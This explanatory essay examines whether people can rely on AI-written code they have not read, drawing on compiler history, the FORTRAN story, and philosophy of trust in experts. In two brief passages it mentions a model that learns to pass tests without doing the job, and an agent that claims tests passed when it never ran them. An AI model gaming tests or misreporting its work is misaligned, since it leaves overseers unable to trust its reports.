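# Relying on code no one has read: what compilers, managers and machine-checked proofs show about trusting AI-written software

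## What does it mean to rely on code one has not read?

Relying on code one has not read means using a program on some basis other than having studied its text. Nearly everyone who uses a computer does this, including programmers. They write in one language, a compiler translates their work into another, and few of them ever look at the translation. Language models now produce much of the code that programmers used to write themselves. Some engineers argue that people should stop reading this code too, as they long ago stopped reading compiler output. Others reply that reading served several purposes at once, and that no other check yet serves them all.

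The dispute arose because AI sped up the writing of code. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could once read a change faster than a junior could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Now a model can write a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that developers' monthly output of changes at Meta rose 51 percent in a year, while the length of each change roughly doubled.

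### A one-line sum

Suppose someone types this request to a coding model, meaning a language model that writes code: "Write a function in C that adds two whole numbers." The answer will look much like this:

```c
int add(int x, int y) {
  return x + y;
}
```

A model that also runs tools, tests its work and edits it over many steps is a coding agent. It might save the function to a file, run it on a few numbers and fix any errors.

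The three lines are source code, the program as people write and maintain it. A processor cannot execute them. A compiler first has to translate them into machine code, the instructions that the processor does execute. *Study Notes* (2026), a programmer's write-up of a lesson on compilers, records what the compiler Clang makes of this function. With optimisation switched on, the result is four bytes long, shown here with a readable equivalent beside them:

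```
8d 04 37    leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax
c3          retq
```

With optimisation off, the same compiler produces eight instructions, which copy both numbers out to memory and fetch them again before adding them.

The short version contains no "add" instruction. Godbolt (2025) explains why in *Addressing the adding situation*. On x86 processors, the ordinary "add" overwrites one of the two numbers it adds. The "lea" (load effective address) instruction is meant for computing memory addresses, which involves adding, and it can put its result somewhere else. The compiler can therefore often save an instruction by using "lea" to add the two numbers as if they were parts of an address. The processor computes that address but never accesses the memory there.

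A C programmer doesn't need to know any of this, because the language serves as an abstraction layer. An abstraction layer is a part of a system that others use through its stated behaviour, without looking at how it works inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a series of such levels, from intention through specification, algorithm, source code and machine code to the physical run of the program. It adds that a detail people ignore at one level must still get attention at a lower one. For example, when a programmer writes x + y without choosing where the result goes, the compiler has to choose.

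A specification is a statement of what a program must do, made independently of how it does it. For the sum it might read: "given any two whole numbers, return their total." What makes such a sentence a specification, on the philosopher Raymond Turner's account in the same encyclopedia entry, is its authority. Where program and specification disagree, the program is wrong. The prompt above has some of that authority but leaves a good deal open, including what should happen when the numbers are very large. On an ordinary machine a C "int" has 32 bits and can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. The function is therefore right only when

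−2³¹ ≤ x + y ≤ 2³¹ − 1,

and it fails the specification just given, although most readers would have passed it at a glance.

Verification means establishing that an output meets its specification, whether or not anyone reads the implementation. A test does this by running the program on chosen inputs. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second, so testers check only a sample. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. A proof uses logic to show that the result is right for every permitted input. But it relies on assumptions, which belong to the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a check to be reliable. These include the checker, its hardware and the specification.

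*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a case in which the limit on large numbers caused a real bug. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. The usual program locates the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the total. Jon Bentley proved such a program correct in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, then tested it. Joshua Bloch wrote the same line for Java's standard library. Both versions could fail on lists of about a billion entries or more. If the ends are at 1.2 and 1.4 billion, the total should be 2.6 billion, but the machine stores roughly minus 1.7 billion, and half of that is not a position in any list.

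The fault went unnoticed for two decades in Bentley's book and for about nine years in Java, until it broke someone's program. Bentley's proof had treated the machine's integers as if they could be arbitrarily large, and no one in the 1980s had a billion-entry list to test with. One of the fixes Bloch first proposed for C was also faulty, because it relied on behaviour that the language standard leaves undefined.

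### What people read code for

A person who reads code may want to know that it works, to know why it works, or to be able to change it. It is possible to achieve one of these aims without the others more often than one might expect, even when the code only computes a sum.

Someone may know that code works without reading any of it. *Study Notes* includes a trial of two versions, one using "add" and one using "lea", on the numbers 1 and 2. Both printed 3, so even someone who understands neither instruction can learn that the versions agree on that input. The write-up treats this result as confirming that the two are logically equivalent, but one pair of numbers cannot show that. Showing it requires knowing why the versions agree, which means understanding what "lea" computes. Knowing why a program works also helps predict where it will fail. Someone who sees that the midpoint calculation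 depends on the total fitting into 32 bits can predict Bloch's failure without testing it on a list of a billion entries.

Programs that behave identically can still differ in how easy they are to change. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), Godbolt wrote the sum x + y in four ways, one of them with a loop. The compiler reduces all four to the same form before it generates machine code, so no test of their behaviour could tell the resulting programs apart. But a maintainer who had to add a guard against oversized totals would much rather start from "return x + y" than from the loop.

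Working programmers seem to use code review for more than finding faults. Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013 and found that only 14 percent concerned defects, a result that Osmani (2026) cites in *The Code Nobody Reads*. The rest were meant to teach, share context, suggest better approaches or uphold a team's habits. A 2026 article, *The End of Code Review*, accepts that review has several goals but argues that coding agents can now serve all of them more cheaply. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, disagrees. He argues that when an experienced engineer cannot understand a change, the confusion shows that the code is too complex, divides the problem badly or hides its purpose. A model cannot provide this signal because it can always process the text.

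The objection is stronger for changing code than for knowing that it works. The "lea" instruction confuses many competent readers, but it still adds correctly. When code confuses one engineer, that is good evidence that it will confuse the next, which matters a great deal if a human will make the next change and less if another agent will.

### Forget the code, remember the product

In a 2025 talk, *Vibe coding in prod*, Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the case for not reading the code. "Vibe coding" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for building software with a model while forgetting that the code exists. A developer who goes back and forth with a model and reviews each edit is not vibe coding in Schluntz's sense, however much of the code the model writes. "Prod" is short for production, meaning the systems an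 organisation depends on. Schluntz acknowledged that most of the successes until then had been games and side projects, where a bug did little harm.

He began with the length of the tasks that models could do, which was then about an hour of a person's work and doubling every seven months. People can review an hour's worth of code, but once a model delivers a day's or a week's worth at a time, anyone who insists on following every step becomes the bottleneck. Later evidence supports this part of the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours.

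Schluntz used two precedents to argue that relying on code one has not read can be responsible. The first was the compiler. He supposed that early developers used compilers but still read the output to see whether it matched what they would have written, until systems grew to a size where "you just have to trust the system". He offered this as a plausible guess and cited no record of it. The second was management, which he called a problem as old as civilisation. A chief technology officer can oversee specialists in fields he or she has never mastered by writing acceptance tests, which check whether their work does what the organisation needs. A product manager who cannot read the code can use the product. A chief executive with no training in accounting can spot-check the figures he or she does understand and build confidence in the whole from those.

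Developers should forget that the code exists but keep the product in mind. Schluntz said that in practice this means finding an abstraction layer they can verify without knowing the implementation beneath it.

Schluntz's comparisons with compilers and managers support slightly different behaviour. Most people who use a compiler check nothing about the machine code, whereas every manager in his examples checks something. His practical advice follows the managers, so it could hold even if the comparison with compilers fails. Critics say that comparison does fail, because a model may answer the same request differently each time.

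Schluntz's main condition for vibe coding concerned technical debt, the shortcuts and messy code that make later changes harder. He knew of no good way to measure it except by reading the code, so his checks can show that a program works but not that anyone will be able to change it. He therefore confined vibe coding mostly to "leaf nodes", parts of a system on which nothing else depends and which few people will need to alter. He thought engineers should still understand the rest of the system in depth, though he expected that boundary to move as models improved. He also wanted inputs and outputs that a person can easily check. He often asks for just three end-to-end tests of the feature, one where everything goes right and two where something fails, and these may be the only code he reads.

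He also said that people with no technical background should not build a business this way, because they do not know which questions to ask. He often spends 15 or 20 minutes gathering requirements and context before the model starts.

Schluntz's main example was a 22,000-line change to Anthropic's code for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward. Claude wrote most of the change, after people spent days working out the requirements and guiding the model. The change was largely in leaf nodes, and engineers reviewed the parts they expected to extend later. They worried most about stability, so they ran long stress tests, and they had designed the system so that they could check its correctness from its inputs and outputs. Schluntz said the team was as confident in this change as in any other, and that the work took a small fraction of the usual time.

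That is a report of confidence from a company that sells the model. Schluntz gave no count of faults found afterwards and no comparison with a similar change that people had read in full. The engineers did read the parts they judged important, so this is an example of selective reading. The system also ran entirely offline, which came out only when an audience member asked about security. Keeping unread code in a leaf node limits how far its flaws can spread through the rest of the program, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can steal. A login page with nothing built on top of it can still leak every password. Running offline removed most of that danger for Anthropic, but few commercial products can run that way.

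### Two costs

By September 2026 Osmani held a position close to Schluntz's, but he paid more attention to where it applies. Two years earlier he had advised developers to review every line a model generated, advice he withdraws in *The Code Nobody Reads*. He still thinks every change needs some review and someone accountable for the decision to ship it, but he no longer thinks a person must read each line closely, and he says another method sometimes works better. He expects close reading of most code to fade in every industry, as soon as people there have other sound reasons to rely on what they ship. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code and acknowledges that he is not neutral, but says he builds it because he believes in it.

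He argues that how fast a team or an industry gets there depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. In Schluntz's example, visible inputs and outputs made the work easy to check, and the consequences of a mistake were small because the system was offline and had little built on top of it. Failures in a hospital's dosing software would be harder to undo, however good its tests were, because a later correction can't take back a dose.

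How hard it is to check unread code and correct its mistakes depends on where the code is used, and that can change. An unread line that adds up the visitors to a web page is easy to check and correct. If the same line is used inside a search routine in a standard library, other people's programs come to depend on it, and the list needed to expose its fault may be larger than anyone can yet store. The repair Bloch published took only a few characters, but he still had to ask everyone with a copy of the algorithm to fix their own.

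## When may one accept what one cannot check oneself?

Long before language models existed, philosophers asked how people can reasonably believe what they cannot check, and most of them had experts and laypeople in mind. They call it epistemic dependence when someone has good reason to believe something only because others have the evidence for it. Suppose a programmer accepts three things without reading them: Clang's four-byte translation of the function that adds two numbers, a colleague's payment routine, and a similar routine from a coding model. The main philosophical accounts treat these cases quite differently.

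### Knowing on someone else's evidence

John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim, and a layperson has none but has good reason to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that the layperson then has good reason to believe the claim too. This reason is odd because it is not evidence for the claim itself. The case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person learns that an expert has evidence for it. If people rely on one another in a chain, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence.

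Hardwig thinks a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim even when unable to conduct the inquiry behind it, judge the results or even understand them. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, since people who always insist on it end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first is sensible, but the layperson then relies on the second expert too. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer when there are signs that an expert is lying, biased or covering for peers.

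To show that experts also accept what they cannot check themselves, Hardwig reproduces the first page of a 1983 physics paper that had 99 authors and was three and a half pages long. The experiment measured how often a beam of light produced particles containing "charm" quarks. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 charm events. One participant, William Bugg, told Hardwig that no single university or laboratory could have done this. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper.

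Hardwig offers two accounts of who knows the result, if it counts as knowledge. Either individuals can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it. He leaves the choice to the reader. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that one need not choose, because a group can hold a belief while individuals also draw on the group as a source.

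In a later paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig looked at what makes someone a dependable source of knowledge. That person has to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and must judge the limits of their own knowledge well. Some of these qualities are matters of moral character, so scientific knowledge depends partly on the ethics of scientists.

The colleague's payment routine fits this account well. The colleague presumably knows why it works, and the programmer has reason to think so. Nobody has studied Clang's translation of this particular function, but engineers wrote and tested the rule that turns such a sum into a "lea" instruction. They can explain why the rule gives the right answer, so the chain ends with them. With the coding model, the chain may not end with anyone. Its developers know how they trained it and how it scored on tests, but they wrote no rule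 for this routine and cannot explain why it is right, so someone or something has to produce the evidence afterwards. A coding agent can do part of this by running tests, whose results are evidence for anyone who examines them.

It also matters whether the programmer could have done the checking. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, discusses a distinction between opaque dependence, where people lack the expertise to assess a colleague's contribution, and translucent dependence, where they have the expertise but leave the work to someone else. Most engineers who ship unread code are in the translucent position, so they can pick out the riskiest parts and read those. The people Schluntz warned not to build a business by vibe coding are in the opaque position.

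### What an outsider can find out

Hardwig described trust in experts as at least partly blind. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman replies that laypeople can often gather evidence about an expert even when they cannot follow the expert's reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence that someone could use to choose between two experts who disagree, and all five have some counterpart in software.

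| Kind of evidence | Compiler | Colleague | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Documentation of its rules | Explanations and answers to objections | The same, but often just as fluent when wrong |
| Agreement from others | A compiler that another team built | A second reviewer | A second model, perhaps with similar training data |
| Appraisals and credentials | Test suites, certification | Degrees, references | Benchmarks, outside evaluations |
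| Interests and biases | Mainly those of its makers | Deadlines, pay, reputation | Its makers' sales, and whatever its training rewarded |
| Track record | Often decades of wide use | Years of work in a team | Often only months for a given version |

Arguments can help even a listener who cannot judge their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first knows more. He warns against judging experts by speed and polish, because well-coached witnesses have these too. A coding model nearly always explains itself quickly and smoothly, so its manner provides little evidence. It is more useful to ask a pointed question, such as what the sum function does with very large numbers, but the programmer has to know enough to ask it.

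To show that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those sponsored by drug companies. This is a reason to want outside evaluations of a coding model as well as its developer's own. Training can also produce something like a bias in the model itself. If developers reward a model for passing tests, it may learn to write code that passes them without doing the job.

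Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can score an expert's predictions without becoming experts themselves, because a question that is hard to answer now can be easy later. In 2001 only specialists could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

A good track record for a piece of code is mostly evidence against the kinds of fault that would have shown by now. Customers soon notice if a payment routine charges them twice, but they may not find out for years that it exposes their card numbers, and they never learn whether the next engineer can understand it. Bloch's binary search also had a good record before it failed on a long enough list.

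### When a second opinion adds little

It seems natural to feel safer when two reviewers approve a change. Goldman shows that the second approval may be worth nothing, even if the second reviewer is exactly as reliable as the first. His argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a person's confidence. For two reviewers, X and Y, it comes to this:

odds that the code is correct, after both approve = odds before × (P(X approves | correct) ÷ P(X approves | faulty)) × (P(Y approves | correct, X approved) ÷ P(Y approves | faulty, X approved))

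Suppose that half of all changes are faulty, and that reviewer X approves 90 percent of correct changes and 30 percent of faulty ones. X's approval triples the odds that a change is correct, raising the chance from 50 to 75 percent. If reviewer Y has the same approval rates and judges independently, Y's approval triples the odds again, to a chance of 90 percent. If Y copies X, Y's approval adds no evidence and the chance stays at 75 percent. Y's judgments may also overlap only partly with X's. If Y approves 96 percent of the correct changes that X has passed and 80 percent of the faulty ones, the chance rises only to about 78 percent.

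Y therefore has to be less likely to approve when X has made a mistake, but doesn't have to be wholly independent of X. Goldman's example of a reviewer who fails this test is a guru's follower who believes whatever the guru believes. The agreement of such followers, however many there are, adds no support to the guru's opinion.

The philosopher David Coady disputes this as a general rule in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion could carry information through the choice of whom to copy. If a good engineer could have followed any of ten reviewers and picked X, that is some evidence that X is worth following. But it is evidence about X in general, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake X made in this particular change.

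Coding models can fail Goldman's test without copying each other directly. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) imagines a script that prepares training data and mistakenly replaces "cout", which C++ programs use for printing, with Python's "print". A model trained on this data would consistently write broken C++, and a second model trained on the same data would be likely to approve it. Mistakes that two producers or checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Measurements show that real models have them. A compiler would reject the broken line because its rules for C++ do not come from that data.

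Chacón Sartori also argues that people and models make mistakes for different reasons. People misremember, lose concentration or reason badly, while models reproduce statistical patterns where these don't apply. If so, once a model has approved some code, a human reviewer may add more assurance than a second model would, even if the human is less accurate overall. Human and model errors still overlap to some extent, because models learn from human code and pick up insecure habits common in it.

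### Accepting by default

Goldman's layperson looks for evidence before believing. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed instead, in "Content Preservation" (1993), that people may accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. Under this Acceptance Principle, they do not first need evidence that the speaker is reliable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives Burge's argument in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge at first held that a belief accepted in this way could sometimes be warranted without any support from experience. He later considered this a large mistake, because one has to perceive words before one can accept them, but he still held that people may accept what they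 are told unless they have reason to doubt it.

Burge extended the idea to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He argued that we may accept a computer's output by default even if the computer doesn't think for itself, because intelligible output indicates a rational source, if only the people who designed the machine. He was disagreeing with some philosophers who had argued that mathematicians who accept a computer's result have only experimental evidence for it, namely evidence that the machine works.

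The principle covers statements that people understand. Most program code is not a statement, including the bytes that Clang produces, which few programmers could read anyway. The principle applies more naturally to Clang's message that a program has compiled without errors, and most easily to a colleague's statement, "I tested this with refunds."

A coding model can produce the same sentence about refunds. Chacón Sartori would object that the sentence expresses no belief, since a model produces the most likely continuation of a text. But he also says that much of the model's training data came from human reasoning. That gives Burge's extension some support, though less than it has for a calculator or a compiler, whose designers worked out in advance why each step would be correct.

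Whoever is right about that, contrary evidence easily overrides default trust. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the voice until he looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a programmer can reasonably believe an agent's report that its tests passed until the log shows that it never ran them. Such logs are often easy to check, so there is seldom a good excuse for relying on default trust when money or safety is at stake.

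### Reliability in place of insight

In Hardwig's examples, some expert usually understands each part. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys studied computations that nobody can follow. A simulation may take billions of steps, far more than a person could examine in a lifetime. Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for that person ever to know all of this.

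Clang is opaque to most of its users, but a patient engineer could trace how it chose the "lea" instruction. A colleague's thinking is opaque too, though one can ask about it. The case for essential opacity looks stronger for a coding model. Each word of its output depends on calculations with billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet trace a whole routine through them in a way that explains why it is correct. But only the process is opaque in this way. The routine is ordinary source code that people can run, test or read, which gives them much more to examine than a simulation that returns a single number.

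Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in "Grounds for Trust" (2018) that people can have good reason to believe the results of an opaque simulation. They called their view computational reliabilism. It builds on a theory that Goldman had put forward in 1979, according to which beliefs are justified when they come from a process that mostly produces true ones. Durán and Formanek named four sources of grounds for thinking a simulation reliable:

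- Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- They can vary the assumptions or use different models and see whether the result survives, which is known as robustness analysis.
- They can look at the history of similar simulations, including the failures.
- They can draw on the judgement of experts who build and use such simulations.

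In "Beyond transparency" (2025), Durán extended the view to machine learning. Durán considers an algorithm reliable, even if no one has looked inside it, as long as people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". These include formal methods, performance measures, the skills of the experts and the research culture around them.

Compilers do well on all four of the original sources, which also have counterparts for coding models. A programmer could test the payment routine, then ask for it again in different words and check that both versions charge the same amounts. Agreement would be limited evidence, for the reason Goldman gives, but any disagreement would be worth investigating. A coding model's history is harder to use as evidence.

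A track record describes how a particular version of a model did on a particular mix of tasks. If a model gets 98 percent of routine tasks and 70 percent of difficult ones right, and nine tasks in ten are routine, it succeeds about 95 percent of the time. Suppose this record encourages its users to give it harder work, until half the tasks are difficult. Its success rate then falls to 84 percent and its failure rate more than triples, although the model has not changed. A good record can therefore become misleading by encouraging people to use the model for tasks the record does not cover.

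Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem. The process behind any single result can be described in many ways, such as "a language model", "this model writing Python" or "this model writing payment code for an unfamiliar system". Each description may have a different success rate, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which rate to use. A programmer would want the narrowest description that still covers enough cases to estimate a rate, but narrow descriptions cover few cases. Even if 300 payment routines had no failures, the programmer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one percent.

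A new version of a model makes the existing figures even more out of date. Goldman accepts that proven experts pass on some credibility to the people they train, and one could argue similarly that a good model is evidence that its successor from the same laboratory will be good. That seems a reasonable first guess, but developers still have to repeat the tests, because retraining can change behaviour in ways nobody intended. Colleagues also change, though usually more slowly. New versions of compilers introduce bugs too, but their engineers can at least see which lines changed.

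The objection does not defeat computational reliabilism, because a track record is only one of the sources of reliability it recognises. But it does make checks on the particular piece of code more important. If someone proves that the payment routine never charges a customer twice, the proof holds whichever version of whichever model wrote the routine. A programmer who depends instead on the model's general reliability needs to know how similar the new task is to the old ones, which may be hard to judge without reading some code.

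On many reliabilist accounts, a belief produced by a reliable process can be justified even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. That may be acceptable as a theory of justification, but it cannot guide programmers who must decide whether to ship code. They need some grounds of their own for thinking that the process is reliable enough, given the damage a failure would do.

### Relying and trusting

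So far, "trust" could have meant only expecting something to work. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that trusting a person also means depending on their good will, which makes betrayal possible. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, are said to have relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

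In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner distinguishes trusting that something is so from trusting someone to do something. For example, he may trust that a colleague is at work this morning without trusting the colleague to be there. If the colleague stayed at home, Faulkner's prediction was wrong, but nobody betrayed him.

When Schluntz spoke of trusting compilers, he was describing reliance in Baier's sense. A compiler has no obligations to its users, and a bad translation is a malfunction. But if the colleague says she tested refunds when she didn't, she has wronged the programmer who believed her. Hardwig's requirements of truthfulness and conscientiousness therefore make sense for her but not for a compiler like Clang. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, tries to show how trust of the kind in Hardwig's examples could itself support knowledge.

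Programmers can decide how to use a coding model without settling whether it can have good will, but they need to know whether it will do what good will leads a colleague to do. A conscientious colleague who learns that a hospital will use her code may take extra care and mention a danger that no one asked about. Trusting her means counting on this without having listed every danger in advance. A coding model may also produce a warning that no one requested, and people can measure how often it does so when it should. Until they have, a conscientious tone is poor evidence that it will produce the next warning they need.

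Baier's distinction also affects where complaints should go. If a payment routine written by a model loses money, it makes sense to feel betrayed by a vendor that knew of the fault and kept quiet, or by a colleague who promised to test the routine and never did, but it may make little sense to feel betrayed by the model.

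## Why did programmers stop reading what compilers produce?

Schluntz guessed that the first people to use compilers read the output until their systems grew too large for that. In their accounts, several people who built or used early compilers agree with him that users read the output at first, mainly to see whether the code was fast enough, though some also wondered whether it was correct. They say much less about when or why users stopped.

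Most of these accounts concern FORTRAN, which IBM released in April 1957 for its 704 computer. FORTRAN was both a language, in which scientists could write formulas much as they would on paper, and the compiler that translated it. John Backus, who led the project, wrote its fullest history. But in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) warned that participants find it hard to be unbiased and can get even basic facts wrong. For years he had told people that the idea of using algebraic notation came from a demonstration at MIT. Then he saw one of his own letters, which showed that his team was planning to use it before they saw the demonstration.

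### The objections of the early 1950s

Before 1954 almost everyone wrote programs in machine code or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. "Automatic programming" meant any system that handed part of this work to the computer. Backus (1981) writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the early systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten. They spent most of their running time on floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part), which the hardware could not yet do. Programmers concluded from this, and from their own struggles with loops, that no machine could write an efficient program. Publicists added to their doubts by claiming that the systems had an almost human understanding of what users wanted. Anyone who looked closely often found a program that did clerical tasks, was full of exceptions, and was both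 slow and hard to use.

Grace Hopper met the blunter objection that computers could only do arithmetic and could not write programs. People kept telling her this, she recalled in her *Keynote Address* (1978) to a conference on the history of programming languages. She had programmed the Navy's Mark I computer at Harvard during the Second World War, and by May 1952 she had a compiler called A-0 running on the UNIVAC I. She documented A-0 line by line because she was sure nobody would believe it worked. She took 200 copies of a paper about it to a meeting in Pittsburgh and carried about 100 home. Later her team showed its managers a small compiler that accepted commands in English, and offered to run the same program in French and German. The managers thought an American computer obviously could not understand foreign languages, and the team spent four months assuring them that it would use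 only English.

A-0 was much simpler than a modern compiler. It took tested pieces of program, called subroutines, from a library, copied them one after another and adjusted the addresses inside them. Programmers had been doing this by hand, and Hopper says they were "lousy" at both the copying and the addition needed to adjust the addresses. A 4 might turn into an A, or a B into 13. She offered the compiler as a cure for errors, arguing that if the subroutines worked, and someone had thoroughly checked the program that joined them, the only major mistakes a programmer could still make were in logic.

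Backus worried that the code FORTRAN produced would be too slow. The 704 had floating-point arithmetic built in and did it about ten times faster than before, so the time wasted by clumsy translation was no longer small by comparison. He believed users might well reject FORTRAN if, in its first months, it turned any reasonable scientific program into machine code that ran only half as fast as hand-written code. When he and two colleagues described their plans to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, the customers doubted the promise of efficiency most. A later history, *The Start of the ALGOL Effort*, also calls inefficiency the biggest problem of automatic coding, though it quotes Backus in support.

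Neither Backus nor Hopper mentions anyone asking in advance whether a compiler might translate a program wrongly, though that is weak evidence about what people privately feared. The fear people did voice, that compiled programs would run slowly, was easy to test, since anyone could write the same program with and without a compiler and time both versions.

IBM had good reason to keep going despite the doubts. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the machine's time. If staff and machine cost the same and debugging took half of the machine's time, programming and debugging together used three-quarters of the budget. Backus expected that share to rise as computers got cheaper.

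### How FORTRAN produced fast code

Much of the difficulty lay in finding entries in tables. Allen (1982), in *A technological review of the FORTRAN I compiler*, gives the example of a program that copies a table B, with ten rows and ten columns, into a table A of the same size. In FORTRAN a programmer would write two loops, one inside the other, to go through the rows and columns. The machine keeps each table as a single line of 100 numbers, one column after another, so the entry in row I and column J lies

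(I − 1) + 10 × (J − 1)

places from the start. Row 3 of column 4 is 32 places along. A simple compiler would make the machine work this out afresh for both tables at each of the 100 steps, multiplication included. An assembly programmer would see that the next entry is always one place further on, and just add one.

The FORTRAN compiler could detect such cases too. For this program, it replaced the two loops with a single loop of four instructions. After a separate instruction sets a counter to 1, the loop fetches a number from B, stores it in A, adds one to the counter and repeats unless the counter has passed 100. The result startled Allen, who worked on compilers at IBM.

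Groups of one to three people wrote the compiler's six sections. The first section read the source code and translated its formulas, removing repeated calculations. The second dealt with loops and tables. The 704 had only three index registers, the small stores that hold counters such as the one above, but this section generated code as if the number were unlimited. The third merged the results into one program. The fourth simulated a run of that program, with random choices at its branches, to estimate how often each part would execute. The fifth used these estimates to assign the three real registers so that the busiest parts would need the fewest transfers to and from memory. The sixth assembled the finished machine code. Backus writes that no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the middle or late 1960s.

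When the team began to get compiled programs, the results often astonished them. The compiler made calculations faster by rearranging them in ways the team would not have thought of as programmers. The same loop statement might produce no instructions in one program and many scattered instructions in another. Yet someone could always explain the result. Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller could work out what had happened to a loop, and Peter Sheridan could say how a formula had changed beyond recognition. On Hardwig's account of expertise, this is a chain of reliance that ends with people who have the evidence, though no one person here had all of it.

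The chain nearly broke once, when Sheldon Best, who wrote the intricate fifth section, went back to MIT before the team had finished debugging it. Two colleagues, Richard Goldberg and David Sayre, had to study his work and draw diagrams of it before they could complete the job.

### What the first users did with the output

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, a 1957 paper by Backus, Beeber and colleagues, describes one programmer's experience. He took a one-day course, consulted the manual and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results. By studying them, he traced the error to a statement he had written. He rewrote it and compiled again, and the program was correct. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would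 not have made the program run appreciably faster. The paper acknowledges that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's authors choose the case.

This programmer found his mistake using only the results and his own source code, without printing out the machine's memory or tracing the instructions as they ran. That worked because the mistake was in that code. If the compiler had mistranslated a correct statement, rereading the statement would not have revealed the error.

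Early users had some reason to suspect the compiler, and they were able to look. Its designers had provided for it to write out the finished program in assembly language on request. George Ryckman supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. It was "great sport" to scan the machine code, recalls Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". Allen writes that some of the code was so good that users thought it was wrong, because they could see no obvious connection with their source. Backus and Heising, in *FORTRAN*, a paper from 1964, put what happened next in one sentence. The computing community "inspected the object programs, found them acceptable", and slowly made more use of the system. ("Object program" was the usual term for the machine code that a compiler produced.)

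Reading a sample of a compiler's output is a sensible way to test it, because the same rules produce every translation. A few careful readings are therefore evidence about the translations nobody reads. That evidence is weaker when the compiler optimises heavily, because how it translates a statement then depends on the surrounding code.

The compiler had faults, including what Ryckman calls "many translation errors". Until late in the summer of 1957, customers all over the country reported problems by telegram, letter and telephone to team member Hal Stern. He passed each problem to whoever was responsible for that section and sent correction cards to every installation. Each installation also received a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick, which the team fondly called the "Tome".

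Such listings could be useful. In *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*, McJones summarises a memoir by John Van Gardner, an IBM engineer at a Lockheed aircraft plant in Georgia where the compiler had begun to behave unpredictably. Van Gardner obtained a listing on microfilm to help track down the cause, which was a hardware fault. McJones also quotes Norm Hardy, who was at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and remembered that it could not compile its large production program until IBM sent a more reliable version of the compiler, a year or more after the first. IBM had left some of the less important optimisations out of the later version.

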